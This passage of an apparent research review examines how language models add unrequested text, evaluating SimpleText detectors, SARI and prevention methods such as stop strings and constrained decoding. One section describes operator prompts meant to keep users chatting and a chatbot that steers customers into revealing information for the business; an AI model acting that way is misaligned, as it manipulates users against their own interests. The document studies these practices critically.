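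The researchers also sent the prompts without a system prompt, the standing instruction an operator can use to tell a model who its users are and how to respond. The results therefore describe each model's default behaviour when it has no information about the reader. A company that builds a product on the same model can ask for shorter or longer responses.

### Closing questions and offers

Assistants often end a response with a question or an offer, such as "Would you like me to turn this into a table?" Some of these questions are necessary. When Borisov and colleagues sent DeepSeek V3.2 only the number 1, it described the number's mathematical properties and then asked whether the user wanted to know something specific. The description was unrequested, but the question alone would have been a good response, since the benchmark's minimal answer to an ambiguous input is often a question.

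An offer of further help after a finished task is out of scope in the broad sense, because the user already has what they asked for. It may still be useful, and it is easier to ignore than an invented fact because users are unlikely to mistake it for part of the answer.

One criticism is that such endings serve the company by keeping people in the conversation. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes a scoring guide for "uncalled-for engagement patterns", which it defines as tactics that prolong a conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. Its examples include teasing information that the assistant could have given at once, telling users that the assistant was waiting for them, and inviting them to return without a concrete task. An offer to make a table is tied to a task and doesn't closely resemble any of these examples, but it prolongs the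 conversation, so a strict rater could count it under the general definition.

Some operators explicitly instruct the model to encourage engagement. *WaLLM* (2025), a study of a chatbot on WhatsApp, reproduces an instruction to write six follow-up questions the user could ask next, "with the goal to make them want to keep using the chatbot". Another of its prompts tells the model to "go beyond simply answering the user's query". In *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026), a customer-service chatbot is designed to obtain a specific piece of information for the business. At each turn, the model chooses whether to ask for it. If it asks, it must first answer the customer's message and then write a sentence that leads naturally to the question.

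These cases complicate the definition of out-of-scope generation because the operator and the user have given the model different tasks. The operator asked for the follow-up question, but the customer did not and may not realise whose interests it serves.

They also don't show why a general-purpose assistant ends with an offer when no operator has asked for one. Preference training could produce this habit without aiming to increase engagement. A rater usually judges one response at a time and may find an offer of further help considerate, but doesn't have to read a similar offer after every message for months, as a regular user does. This is a conjecture, because none of the experiments on length measured closing offers separately, and published counts of how often assistants make them are hard to find.

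A company could test the criticism that closing offers serve engagement by removing them from a random half of conversations. If users who saw the offers completed more of their tasks, or completed them sooner, the offers would be helping. If those users only sent more messages, the criticism would be much stronger.

### When people want the extra text

Many people want longer answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares the qualities people say they value in AI responses with those they actually reward. Length influenced their judgments more than any other feature, although the survey had not asked about it. In their comments, 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed responses, while 7% asked for shorter ones. These requests matched how much weight participants gave to length when judging responses, but their stated priorities did not help predict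 that weight.

A preference for longer answers is therefore not always a rater's mistake. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) argues that a reward model whose scores had no correlation with length might misrepresent what people want, since they often rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a short, vague one, and some explicitly ask for detail. Length bias is only the preference that remains when quality is equal, and it is hard to isolate because longer answers usually contain more information.

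Extra text can also contain objections that a user needs to hear but would rather not. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged every poster to be at fault. After adjustment for the model and the post, responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, apparently because disagreement takes more explaining. A blunt demand for brevity might therefore remove objections along with padding, although the length penalty in the same paper did not make the small model significantly more likely to give in to users.

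As with translations, the value of an addition also depends on who or what receives the output. One YapBench prompt is a request for a command that counts the lines in a file, and the minimal answer is "wc -l file.txt". A beginner in a chat may be glad to learn that "wc" stands for word count and that the result includes the file's name. A program that runs whatever the model returns needs the command alone, because it would try to execute the explanation too.

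## How well automatic detectors work

In published tests, automatic detectors came close to perfect only at recognising sentences copied from the source. They were much worse at finding the additions that human annotators had marked. Better detectors could remove unrequested text before a program runs a model's output, which would make the program safer. They would also let researchers count additions in far more outputs, because people wouldn't have to read each one.

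### Five kinds of detector

Most of the detectors with published scores come from SimpleText 2025, where nine teams entered a task on identifying and avoiding hallucination. The teams took five main approaches.

The simplest detector matches the output's words with the source's. Papandreou, Bakker and Kamps (2025), in *University of Amsterdam at the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Track*, align the two texts and count any output sentence left over at the end as extra. This method needs no training, but it can't distinguish an invented sentence from a useful definition, because neither matches the source.

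Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples. Arampatzis and Arampatzis (2025), in *DUTH at CLEF 2025 SimpleText Track*, recorded which of 3,000 informative terms each sentence contained, then trained standard classifiers on that data. Largey, Wu and Mansouri (2025), in *AIIRLab Systems for CLEF 2025 SimpleText*, trained a cross-encoder, a small language model that takes the abstract and the output sentence together as input and returns a single classification.

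An entailment model estimates whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches*, Marturi and Elwazzan (2025) split each abstract into overlapping 100-word passages and used an entailment model to compare each passage with the output sentence. They kept the highest probabilities of entailment and contradiction. An unrequested addition usually neither follows from the source nor contradicts it, so a detector that checks only for contradictions will miss most additions.

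A general-purpose language model can also act as a detector if the prompt describes the error. In *UBOnlp Report at the SimpleText lab of CLEF 2025*, Vendeville, Ermakova and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o that hallucinations include distorted facts and unsupported new information, and asked it to answer only "True" or "False" for each sentence.

Pattern rules label sentences by their surface features. In *SINAI in SimpleText CLEF 2025*, Collado-Montañez, Ortiz-Zambrano and colleagues (2025) searched the training data for features associated with one label, such as having only one word or ending in two spaces, and used them to label new sentences.

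### How to score a detector

Suppose that 157 of 1,000 outputs contain an addition. A detector flags 200 outputs, and 80 of them really have one. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 80/200 = 0.40. Its recall, the share of additions it finds, is 80/157 = 0.51. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 is 0.45, and accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 0.80. A detector that never flagged anything would find no additions, yet its accuracy would be 0.84. Accuracy can therefore mislead when one class is much more common than the other.

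Many detectors give each output a score, and the user decides how high the score must be to count as a flag. Two measures cover all possible cut-offs at once:

- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen output with the error scores higher than a randomly chosen output without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.
- AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) is the average precision as the cut-off falls and recall rises from 0 to 1. Guessing gives a value equal to the prevalence, so an AUPRC of 0.25 is excellent for an error in 1% of outputs and worthless for one in 25%.

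### Detection without the source

In Task 2.1 of SimpleText 2025, teams labelled single sentences from earlier systems' outputs as spurious or not, once without the source abstracts and once with them. Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues, who organised the task, conclude that software can detect overgeneration and distortion "with high accuracy, even without access to the original source text".

High accuracy is easy to reach on the test data because 3,006 of the 3,336 sentences in the half without sources were labelled "spurious". A detector that flagged every sentence in that half would have an accuracy of 90%, a precision of 0.90, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95. The table compares this baseline with some of the entries.

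| Detector, no source | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC | Spurious sentences flagged | Clean sentences left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every sentence | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Collado-Montañez and colleagues, pattern rules | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 100% | 11% |
| Marturi and Elwazzan, trained classifier | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 97% | 31% |
| Arampatzis and Arampatzis, decision trees | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 97% | 27% |
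| Arampatzis and Arampatzis, logistic regression | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 79% | 60% |
| Marturi and Elwazzan, prompted Llama 3.3 70B | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 78% | 62% |
| Vendeville, Ermakova and colleagues, prompted GPT-4o | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 21% | 83% |

The last column follows from the published recall and AUROC. Teams submitted only yes-or-no labels, so the AUROC is the average of the last two columns.

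The pattern rules came first in the official ranking, although they left only about 36 of the 330 clean sentences unflagged. They treated one-word sentences as clean and all others as spurious. In the training data for the other half of the task, 244 of the 262 clean one-word sentences were just a full stop, so the rules probably beat the baseline by recognising stray punctuation.

Entries that were better at telling clean sentences from spurious ones ranked lower. Logistic regression recognised 60% of the clean sentences but missed 21% of the spurious ones, so its F1 fell below the baseline's. Averaging F1 over both classes would change the order. A rough calculation from the published figures gives 0.65 for the decision trees, 0.60 for logistic regression, 0.58 for the pattern rules and 0.47 for flagging everything.

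Collado-Montañez and colleagues attribute their high score largely to the choice of measure. The organisers also acknowledge that the accuracy without the source "may be partly due to the class imbalance in the data". The imbalance probably explains most of it, since the best accuracy was only one percentage point above the baseline.

An AUROC of 0.70 shows some ability to tell the classes apart. But the prompted Llama model also had source text, because Marturi and Elwazzan searched the abstracts for the five passages most similar to each sentence and included them in the prompt. Logistic regression reached almost the same AUROC from the sentence alone, so it is better evidence that spurious sentences can be detected from their wording. Remarks such as "Here's the simplified sentence" are easy to recognise without a source, and a classifier might also learn that plain vocabulary suggests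 a rewritten sentence.

Classifiers may also have learned patterns specific to particular systems. All 1,241 training sentences that ended in two spaces were spurious, which looks like a formatting quirk unrelated to their content. The organisers print a training example and a test example with the same system number, so at least one system contributed to both sets. A detector trained on these data could do worse on outputs from a system that wasn't in its training data.

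The high prevalence also makes precision higher in the test than it would be in use. In the test, 95% of the sentences that logistic regression flagged were flagged correctly. Human annotators found additions in 15.7% of SimpleText's 2024 outputs. At that prevalence, with the same rates of correct and false flags, logistic regression would correctly flag about 124 of every 1,000 outputs and wrongly flag about 337, so only 27% of its flags would be right.

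### Detection with the source

The teams scored much higher when they could compare each sentence with its abstract. In this half of the task, 3,033 of the 3,379 sentences were spurious.

| Detector, with source | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC | Spurious sentences flagged | Clean sentences left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every sentence | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Largey and colleagues, cross-encoder | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 99% | 91% |
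| Collado-Montañez and colleagues, copy-matching rule | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 95% | 100% |
| Largey and colleagues, similarity features | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 100% | 54% |
| Marturi and Elwazzan, prompted Llama 3.3 70B | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 76% | 60% |
| Vendeville, Ermakova and colleagues, prompted GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 71% | 67% |
| Marturi and Elwazzan, entailment | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 31% | 75% |
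| Marturi and Elwazzan, contradiction | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 12% | 88% |

The cross-encoder clearly beat the baseline at detecting sentences labelled spurious, but that label can also apply to ordinary simplifications. The organisers labelled a sentence spurious if more than 10% of its tokens were unmatched. One new word is enough in a sentence of up to nine tokens, and two are enough in a sentence of 16, but ordinary simplification replaces more words than that.

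Largey and colleagues give a typical example, in which a system rendered the source's remark that existing measures have not captured "instantaneous fairness" as "Fairness is not ensured." This paraphrase is loose and arguably inaccurate, but it adds nothing to the text. It was labelled "spurious", while a word-for-word copy of the source sentence was labelled "not spurious".

The clean class consists mostly of such copies. Collado-Montañez and colleagues found that 790 of the 1,399 clean training sentences appeared in the source verbatim or nearly so, and another 262 were single words or punctuation marks. Together these make up 75% of the class. Under the rule, even a lone full stop is clean, because every abstract contains one to align it with. A list number such as "3." counted as spurious, presumably because the abstract had no matching numeral.

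The organisers had computed the label by comparing words with the source, so a detector with the same source could reproduce the labelling rule. The copy-matching rule exploits this. It removes common words from a sentence and labels the sentence clean if the rest of it appears in the abstract. One-word sentences also count as clean, and everything else counts as spurious. The rule ignores meaning, yet its AUROC was higher than the cross-encoder's.

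The cross-encoder may have learned something more useful, but these data can't show it. A better test would use sentences that people judged to be faithful paraphrases. If the cross-encoder flagged most of them, it would be detecting rewording.

The same problem makes the language models' low scores hard to interpret, because a model loses points for correctly accepting a faithful paraphrase that is labelled "spurious". Collado-Montañez and colleagues combined their copy-matching rule with Llama 3.1 8B, which could classify one of the remaining sentences as clean if its confidence was high enough. F1 was 0.88 with a 95% confidence threshold, 0.96 with a 99% threshold, and 0.98 with the rule alone. The lower scores may reflect mistakes by the model, or correct classifications of paraphrases that were labelled spurious.

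The entailment result can be read the same way. If that entry flagged sentences that did not follow from the abstract, the model classified 69% of the "spurious" sentences as supported. But it also flagged a quarter of the clean sentences, most of which were copies or punctuation, so its classifications were not reliable either.

In one entry, Largey and colleagues gave three language models examples of both classes and had them vote on each sentence. The vote had an accuracy of 0.10 and an F1 of 0, which means it never correctly flagged a spurious sentence. An error in processing the models' answers probably caused this, because even poor classifiers would normally flag a few spurious sentences by chance. Largey and colleagues conclude instead that the models struggled with the task.

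### Detection of errors that people have marked

Human labels are a harder test because they do not depend on matching words. Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor ran six existing measures on their collection of 2,659 annotated simplifications:

- FactCC is a classifier trained on artificially altered summaries to judge whether a text is consistent with its source.
- LENS predicts how people would rate a simplification.
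- FEQA and QAGS generate questions and check whether the source and the output give the same answers.
- FactAcc extracts names and the relations between them, then compares these facts.
- BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning, using a language model's internal representations of their words.

The table shows the AUPRC of each measure for the three error types closest to unrequested additions. Random guessing would give an AUPRC about equal to the prevalence of the error type.

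| Error type | Prevalence | FactCC | LENS | FEQA | QAGS | FactAcc | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope generation | 0.157 | 0.249 | 0.201 | 0.180 | 0.166 | 0.152 | 0.106 |
| Prompt misalignment | 0.036 | 0.120 | 0.021 | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| Topic shift | 0.057 | 0.150 | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.031 |

FactCC was the best of the six detectors for all three types of error. Its AUPRC was 1.6 times the prevalence for out-of-scope generation, 2.6 times for topic shift and 3.3 times for prompt misalignment. For out-of-scope generation, its AUPRC was only about 25%, so most of its flags would be wrong at a typical cut-off.

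The weak results are unsurprising, because developers built most of these measures to find false or unsupported statements, and an out-of-scope addition can be true. The annotators also agreed only modestly on simplification errors, which limits how well any detector can score against their labels.

Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor probably treated a high BERTScore similarity as a sign of error, when it is a sign of the absence of error, and this made BERTScore's results worse than they should be. On the simpler question of whether an output had any error at all, its AUROC was 0.23, against 0.68 for FactCC. An uninformative score would give about 0.5, so 0.23 means that BERTScore separated the two groups in the wrong direction. Reversing it would give 1 − 0.23 = 0.77, the best result of all. The same mistake would also explain why BERTScore's AUPRC for out-of-scope generation is below the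 prevalence. The researchers instead take the low AUROC as a sign that BERTScore has limited value for ranking errors.

### Classifying the type of error

Task 2.2 used the same human labels but let teams build detectors for the task. The organisers supplied 42,392 training examples, made by inserting errors into error-free simplifications with algorithms and language models. Teams then had to name every error type in each real output.

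Marturi and Elwazzan had the best F1, 0.374, for the simplification group, which includes out-of-scope generation. They combined a trained classifier with judgments from Llama 3.3 70B. To interpret this score, we need to compare it with the F1 from flagging everything, which depends on how the organisers calculated the group scores.

The organisers seem to have scored each of the four types of simplification error separately and averaged the results, although their description says that an output counts as positive if it has any error in the group. One entry found no simplification errors, so its AUPRC for the group should be about the same as the prevalence. It was 0.136, which is close to the average prevalence of the four types (0.130) and far from 0.439, the proportion of outputs in which annotators found at least one simplification error. If the scores are averages, flagging every output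 would give an F1 of about 0.23, which the winning entry beat. Under the method the organisers describe, it would give 0.61, far above the winning score.

The group average can also hide a total failure on one type. Arampatzis and Arampatzis publish separate results for each type from a classifier that compared the meanings of source and output:

| Error type | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
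|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of informative content | 0.212 | 0.460 | 0.290 | 0.33 |
| Out-of-scope generation | 0.111 | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.27 |
| Topic shift | 0.054 | 0.185 | 0.084 | 0.11 |
| Prompt misalignment | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.07 |

A recall of 0.008 means the classifier found about three of the roughly 400 outputs with out-of-scope generation. It flagged fewer than 30 outputs for this error, with lower precision than random flagging would have achieved. It found one of the 96 cases of prompt misalignment.

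This was one of the weaker entries, so its results don't show the limits of detection, but they may reflect a problem that affected every team. The classifier learned from artificial errors, and the researchers chose its cut-offs to suit similar data. An addition inserted by an algorithm may look quite different from one that a model writes after finishing its task. Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues also suspect that the switch from artificial to real errors lowered the scores, along with overlapping labels and the rarity of some error types.

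Language models that had not been trained on the artificial errors did somewhat better. GPT-4o, prompted with all the error definitions and three worked examples, scored 0.292 for the simplification group. In one example, the source is about Bob's love of fruit, and the output adds that he wrote a poem about apples. Largey and colleagues asked three smaller models about each error type separately and flagged an error if at least two of them reported it. This vote scored 0.239, less than the 0.300 that Llama scored alone. The prompt told the models that most sentences did not contain the error, which may have made it rarer for two of them to report it.

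Formatting errors were easier to detect. The best entry scored 0.472 for the alignment group, which covers missing symbols and prompt misalignment, compared with about 0.05 for flagging everything. A detector can spot a leftover prompt tag or a second instruction from the output alone, but it has to check the source to recognise an invented sentence about the right subject. Comments around a translation are probably easy to detect for the same reason as leftover tags. In the audit of WMT outputs, people agreed with about 90% of Gemini's flags.

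The organisers suggest using software to filter out error-free simplifications and having people review a sample of the rest. This could save annotators some work, since the best entry scored 0.763 at recognising error-free outputs. But it would be risky for studying additions, because the published scores don't show how many outputs with an addition the filter would wrongly pass as error-free. Annotators could estimate that number by also reading a random sample of the outputs the filter passed.

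### Detectors in 2026

SimpleText repeated its hallucination task in 2026, as announced in *CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track Simplify Scientific Text (and Nothing More)*. The new edition has five error types, so it could show which additions detectors find and which they miss, depending on how the organisers labelled the data. If they again labelled ungrounded content by matching words with the source, a high score could again mean only that a detector had learned the matching rule.

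Work on detecting unsupported content now also covers models that process images. In July 2026, *Second CFP* (Li, 2026) invited teams to join SHROOM-Visions, a shared task on finding the exact words these models hallucinate in Chinese, English, French and Italian. A detector that marks words would be more useful for removing additions than one that judges whole outputs, because software could delete the marked words and keep the rest. But a hallucination detector would probably not mark additions that are true, so they would stay in the output.

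### Why SARI misses additions

If detectors are unreliable, it might seem safer to rely on the standard quality score and assume that a system with many additions will score badly. SARI doesn't work this way, and its formula shows why:

SARI = 100 × (F_add + F_keep + P_delete) / 3

F_add is the F1 for words the system added, counting an added word as correct if a reference added it too. F_keep is the corresponding F1 for words kept from the source, and P_delete is the precision of deletions. The full calculation averages these scores over sequences of one, two, three and four words.

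An invented sentence mainly affects F_add, which is usually low already because two people rarely choose the same new words. Suppose the reference and the system each add 40 words, and four match. Precision and recall are both 0.10, so F_add is 0.10. If the system then appends an invented sentence of 20 new words, none in the reference, precision falls to 4/60, recall stays the same, and F_add falls to 0.08. For single words, this lowers the score by 100 × 0.02 / 3, or about 0.7 points out of 100. Small differences in which source words the system keeps or deletes can easily change the score by more than that.

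Two of the Amsterdam team's systems illustrate the result. Using the alignment procedure, Papandreou and colleagues found extra content in six of 9,160 simplified sentences from a model trained on medical simplifications, and in 4,226 (46%) from a Llama model prompted to replace jargon. Their paper gives both systems a SARI of 38.7, but the Llama model may have scored higher, because its 38.7 may come from a smaller set of summaries. In the results that Vendeville, Ermakova and colleagues reproduce, one of the team's Llama entries scores 40.92 on the full set of 217 summaries and 38.76 on a smaller set of 37.

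The two systems got similar SARI scores with very different outputs. The trained model mostly deleted text, so its output was about a third as long as the source and contained almost no new words. The Llama entry's output was about as long as the source, and most of its words were new. Comparing lengths would have revealed this difference, but not how much of the extra text was useful. Papandreou and colleagues note that some of it explained jargon, while a significant number of cases contained noise or the model's commentary.

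Scores for whole abstracts also show no consistent link between SARI and extra content. One of Marturi and Elwazzan's systems had a SARI of 42.92, about two points below the best entry, although the organisers, using alignment, counted extra content in 538 of its 666 outputs (81%). But among the Amsterdam team's systems, the one with the highest SARI (41.8) had extra content in 27% of outputs, and the one with the lowest (35.6) had it in 91%.

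The 81% figure is probably less reliable than the counts for single sentences. The system's outputs were on average half as long as their sources, and Papandreou and colleagues warn that long abstracts and extensive deletions make alignment difficult. Some of the flagged endings may be legitimate summaries of the source. Neither Papandreou and colleagues nor the organisers checked the count against human judgements.

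Researchers could test SARI more directly, without relying on alignment, by appending an irrelevant sentence to every output of a good system and recalculating the score. They could then repeat the test, appending a definition that readers need instead. If SARI suits this problem, the score should fall sharply with the irrelevant sentence and stay level or rise with the definition.

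## Comparisons of ways to prevent it

Detectors are too unreliable to remove every addition afterwards, so it would be better if systems did not produce additions at all. Task 2.3 of SimpleText 2025 asked teams to try this and to submit each baseline run with a grounded run, which came from a system built to keep to the content of the source. Only two teams took part. One team's grounded runs had far fewer extra sentences than its baseline, but the other team's sentence-level grounded run had more than twice as many as its baseline.

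### Paired runs in SimpleText 2025

Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues counted extra content with the alignment procedure described earlier, which they call an "imperfect proxy". In the table, the counts cover the whole test set, while the other columns cover 217 abstracts. The reading grade estimates the US school grade needed to follow a text, based on the length of its sentences and words. The sources have a reading grade of about 13.

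| Run | Inputs with extra content | SARI | Length (source = 1) | Reading grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largey and colleagues, baseline | 394 of 9,160 (4.3%) | 29.80 | 0.83 | 11.2 |
| Largey and colleagues, grounding prompt | 17 of 9,160 (0.2%) | 40.90 | 0.63 | 11.3 |
| Largey and colleagues, grounding prompt and detector | 15 of 9,160 (0.2%) | 40.82 | 0.63 | 11.3 |
| Marturi and Elwazzan, sentence baseline | 206 of 9,160 (2.2%) | 42.98 | 0.48 | 7.8 |
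| Marturi and Elwazzan, sentences revised | 477 of 9,160 (5.2%) | 33.41 | 0.96 | 13.0 |
| Marturi and Elwazzan, abstract baseline | 538 of 666 (81%) | 42.92 | 0.49 | 9.9 |
| Marturi and Elwazzan, abstracts revised | 504 of 666 (76%) | 42.06 | 0.62 | 12.8 |

In the first pair, the grounded runs had fewer additions, but Largey and colleagues changed several things at once, any of which could have caused the reduction. Their baseline was a Llama 3.1 8B model that they had fine-tuned on medical simplifications. For the grounded runs, they used Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning, gave it the paragraph around each sentence, and told it that the result must be grounded in that paragraph.

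The prompts that Largey and colleagues print don't support the organisers' suggestion that the team succeeded by asking for only the simplified text. The baseline prompt told the model not to include any other text, but the grounding prompt has no such instruction.

The surrounding paragraph may have helped, since a model that is given the real next sentence is probably less likely to invent one. But context alone doesn't prevent additions. *LLM-Guided Planning and Summary-Based Scientific Text Simplification* (Marturi and Elwazzan, 2025) describes a baseline that also received the whole abstract and the next sentence, and its output still had extra content for 2.2% of inputs. Some of this content may not be invented, because the system could merge a sentence with the next one, and the alignment would then count the next sentence's content as extra.

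The 11-point rise in SARI also has little to do with removing additions. The abstracts have about 20 sentences each, so the baseline averaged less than one extra sentence per abstract. Removing the extra sentences would probably raise SARI by less than a point. The grounded outputs were also much shorter, and suitable deletions raise SARI. After the competition, Largey and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning and reported a SARI of 42.05, apparently on a smaller set of 37 abstracts. On that set, the baseline scored 31.27 and the grounded run 43.63, so most of the gain probably came from dropping the fine-tuning.

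In the third run, the team's cross-encoder checked each simplification. If it flagged one as spurious, the model tried again, up to five times, with a note that the previous attempt was not grounded. The number of extra sentences fell from 17 to 15, which could easily be chance. With so few additions left, the cross-encoder had little to catch. It was also trained on labels that treat ordinary rewording as spurious, so many of its flags may have been wrong.

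Marturi and Elwazzan instead added a second step, in which they gave Llama 3.3 70B the baseline's simplification and a reference document. They asked it to correct anything fabricated, contradictory or unrelated, or to return the text unchanged if it was already correct. The prompt did not tell the model to keep the text simple. The sentence-level outputs doubled in length, and their reading grade rose almost to that of the source. The model seems to have repaired the simplifications largely by restoring the source text.

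This may also explain why the count of extra sentences rose. If the reference document was the whole abstract, the model could have added facts from neighbouring sentences, which the alignment would count as extra even though they are true. Either way, the result doesn't support Marturi and Elwazzan's conclusion that language models are effective as "high-precision post-editors". They base this on the revised texts' greater similarity to the sources and references, but copying the source also increases similarity to the source.

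For whole abstracts, the revision reduced the share with extra content by only five percentage points. This may not be a real improvement, because alignment works poorly when a system deletes much of a long text, and the revised versions deleted less.

### Instructions and worked examples

The simplest remedy is to ask for only the result. Briakou and colleagues say in a footnote that this works "quite well" for translation, but give no figures. The SimpleText results show that it isn't enough for every system, since the 4.3% baseline had such an instruction.

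A related instruction worked even less well for Papandreou and colleagues, whose Llama prompt ended with "Write one simplified sentence:". According to the alignment, the output had extra content for 46% of source sentences. In one example, the model turned a sentence about a treatment for bleeding in the brain into a list of three risks and two further sentences. Most of that content comes from the source, but the model did not keep to one sentence.

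The repetition penalty they used may have contributed. It makes tokens less likely if they have already appeared. In Llama 3's chat template, the same token ends both the user's message and the response, and common software applies the penalty to tokens in the prompt too. If the team used that template and software, the penalty made it harder for the model to stop. Turning the penalty off would be an easy way to test this possible explanation.

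The evidence for worked examples is stronger, since they almost eliminated extra text in the translation study described earlier. Condrey combined seven examples with an instruction to output only the simplified sentence, but used no examples for languages other than English. Condrey does not compare the rates of additions, so it is unclear how much the examples helped.

Prompts can also restrict what a model claims. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three models to explain unusual days in students' sleep, activity or mood, using data from phones and other sources. With one prompt, they asked only what might have caused the change. With the other, they told the model to use only the listed evidence, mention missing data, separate observations from inferences and express uncertainty. They then used a language model to check 14,922 explanations for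 16 kinds of unsupported claim, such as blaming stress without evidence.

The restrictive prompt reduced the average share of these problems from 0.168 to 0.098 in the first dataset, from 0.139 to 0.083 in the second and from 0.142 to 0.090 in the third. In the first dataset, the average explanation had about 1.6 kinds of unsupported claim instead of 2.7. The reduction was about 60% for GPT-5-nano, 23–46% for Llama 3.2 3B and 6–18% for Qwen 2.5 7B. In some conditions where Llama had made few such claims, the restrictive prompt slightly increased them.

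These figures can serve as evidence that instructions can reduce unsupported content, but they aren't rates of out-of-scope generation. The user had asked for a cause, so an unsupported cause is a bad answer rather than an unrequested addition. The restrictive prompt also asked for extra remarks about uncertainty and missing data, which could make a response longer. Two researchers scored 100 explanations to test the checklist, but they compared their scores with each other's, not with those of the model that scored the full set.

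Giving the models more evidence did not reliably help. In one dataset, the score under the open prompt stayed at about 0.17 however much evidence the model received. Zhu and colleagues suggest that extra context can give a model more material to build plausible but unsupported stories from. This is another reason to doubt that supplying the surrounding paragraph would be enough to keep a simplification within its source.

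### Delimiters, stop strings and cleaning

A delimiter is a fixed piece of text that marks where the result begins or ends. Largey and colleagues needed one because their fine-tuned Mistral model repeated its instructions and the source before giving the simplification. They told the model to start its response with "Simplification:", and their software split the output at that label. An earlier Llama model, trained without the label, produced so much surrounding text that they did not submit its outputs.

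The label marks only where the simplification begins, so if the model adds an invented sentence afterward, the software keeps both. The label can also appear more than once. A model that repeats its instructions will repeat the label they contain, so splitting at the first occurrence could return part of the instructions. Splitting at the last occurrence avoids this, but if the model then invents another exercise, the software may return the answer to that exercise instead.

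Stop strings deal with the end of the output. The software checks the text as the model writes it and halts generation when a chosen string appears. For example, stopping at "Human:" would prevent a model from writing the user's next message. This works even if the model doesn't produce its stop token, but someone has to predict what the unwanted text will look like. A stop string can't catch an invented next sentence, because it starts like any other sentence. In SimpleText's 2024 outputs, errors with recognisable tags, called prompt misalignment, were much rarer than out-of-scope generation.

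A stop string can also cut off good text. Stopping at the first line break would remove a comment in the next paragraph, but it would also remove everything after the first item of a list. Stopping at the first full stop would remove the second sentence of a simplification that properly splits one long sentence into two.

Cleaning removes unwanted text after the model has finished. Condrey compiled more than 40 patterns for finding it, including role labels such as "Assistant:", stock phrases such as "hope this helps" and "Great question", and formatting such as bullet points. Condrey used them as clues for a classifier, which is safer than deleting every match because some matches belong in the output. "Here is" can introduce a comment or be part of the requested text, and a bulleted list may be the clearest way to present several side effects.

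Papandreou and colleagues also cleaned their Llama outputs, and say that this played a key role in making them clearer. But the 46% rate is for the outputs they submitted, so the cleaning evidently missed a lot. The organisers add that extra content can be harder to remove accurately from whole abstracts than from single sentences, because some abstracts are very long.

A trained detector could recognise additions that have no fixed wording, but deleting every sentence it flagged would remove some good sentences and leave some bad ones. In SimpleText 2026, the best system that Condrey lists for identifying faulty sentences had a macro F1 of 0.82, which is the average of its scores for faulty and correct sentences.

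Another option is to generate several outputs and choose one, as Condrey's system did. A quarter of each candidate's score depended on length, with full marks for having between 55% and 85% as many words as the source. A 15-word simplification of a 20-word source would be within this range, but adding an invented eight-word sentence would take it to 115% and lower its score. The largest part of the score, 40%, measured how many source words the candidate kept, which an extra sentence can't reduce. The system had the highest SARI of any sentence-level entry, but SARI can't show whether the selection removed additions. Selection also can't remove additions if every candidate contains one.

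### Structured output

Many programs ask models for JSON, a text format that puts each piece of data in a named field. Constrained decoding enforces such a format while the model is writing. At each step, the software works out which tokens could still lead to valid output and gives all others a probability of zero. If V(x) is the set of permitted tokens after the text x, the new probability of a permitted token w is

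p_new(w | x) = p(w | x) / Σ p(v | x), summed over all v in V(x)

Suppose a model that should output JSON gives "Here", which would start a comment, a probability of 0.70 and an opening brace 0.20. If the software permits only a brace as the first token, the brace's probability becomes 1 and the model can't start the comment. Once the JSON is complete, the software can permit only the stop token, so the model can't add anything afterward either.

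The method is much weaker inside a text field. Suppose that a schema, which specifies the permitted fields, allows one field called "simplified" that contains text. Both of these outputs are valid:

```json
{"simplified": "Researchers are studying cars that drive themselves."}
```

```json
{"simplified": "Researchers are studying cars that drive themselves. This is a fascinating study!"}
```

Constrained decoding can force the output to fit a schema, but a free-text field still accepts any sentence, including an opinion, a translation or a refusal. A second field for notes gives the model a separate place for comments, but it can still put them in the main field. Constrained decoding excludes additions completely only when the schema also limits the content, for example to "yes" or "no". That works for classification but not for text simplification, where the output has to be free text.

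### Whether format constraints lower quality

Researchers disagree about how much these constraints reduce performance. According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Tam and colleagues found in 2024 that strict formats reduced performance on reasoning tasks by 10–30%. One likely reason is that the format can force a model to give an answer before working it out.

*The Format Tax* (2026) compares ten models on competition maths, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and open-ended writing, with four output formats. Open-weight models performed worse than with free text in most combinations of model, task and format. Their performance dropped with or without constrained decoding, so asking for a format can be enough to reduce it. Recent closed models showed almost no drop.

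Small models may have more trouble with required formats. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, producing the format can be a substantial part of the task. The main danger is a wrong answer that fits the schema, because software that checks only the format will accept it.

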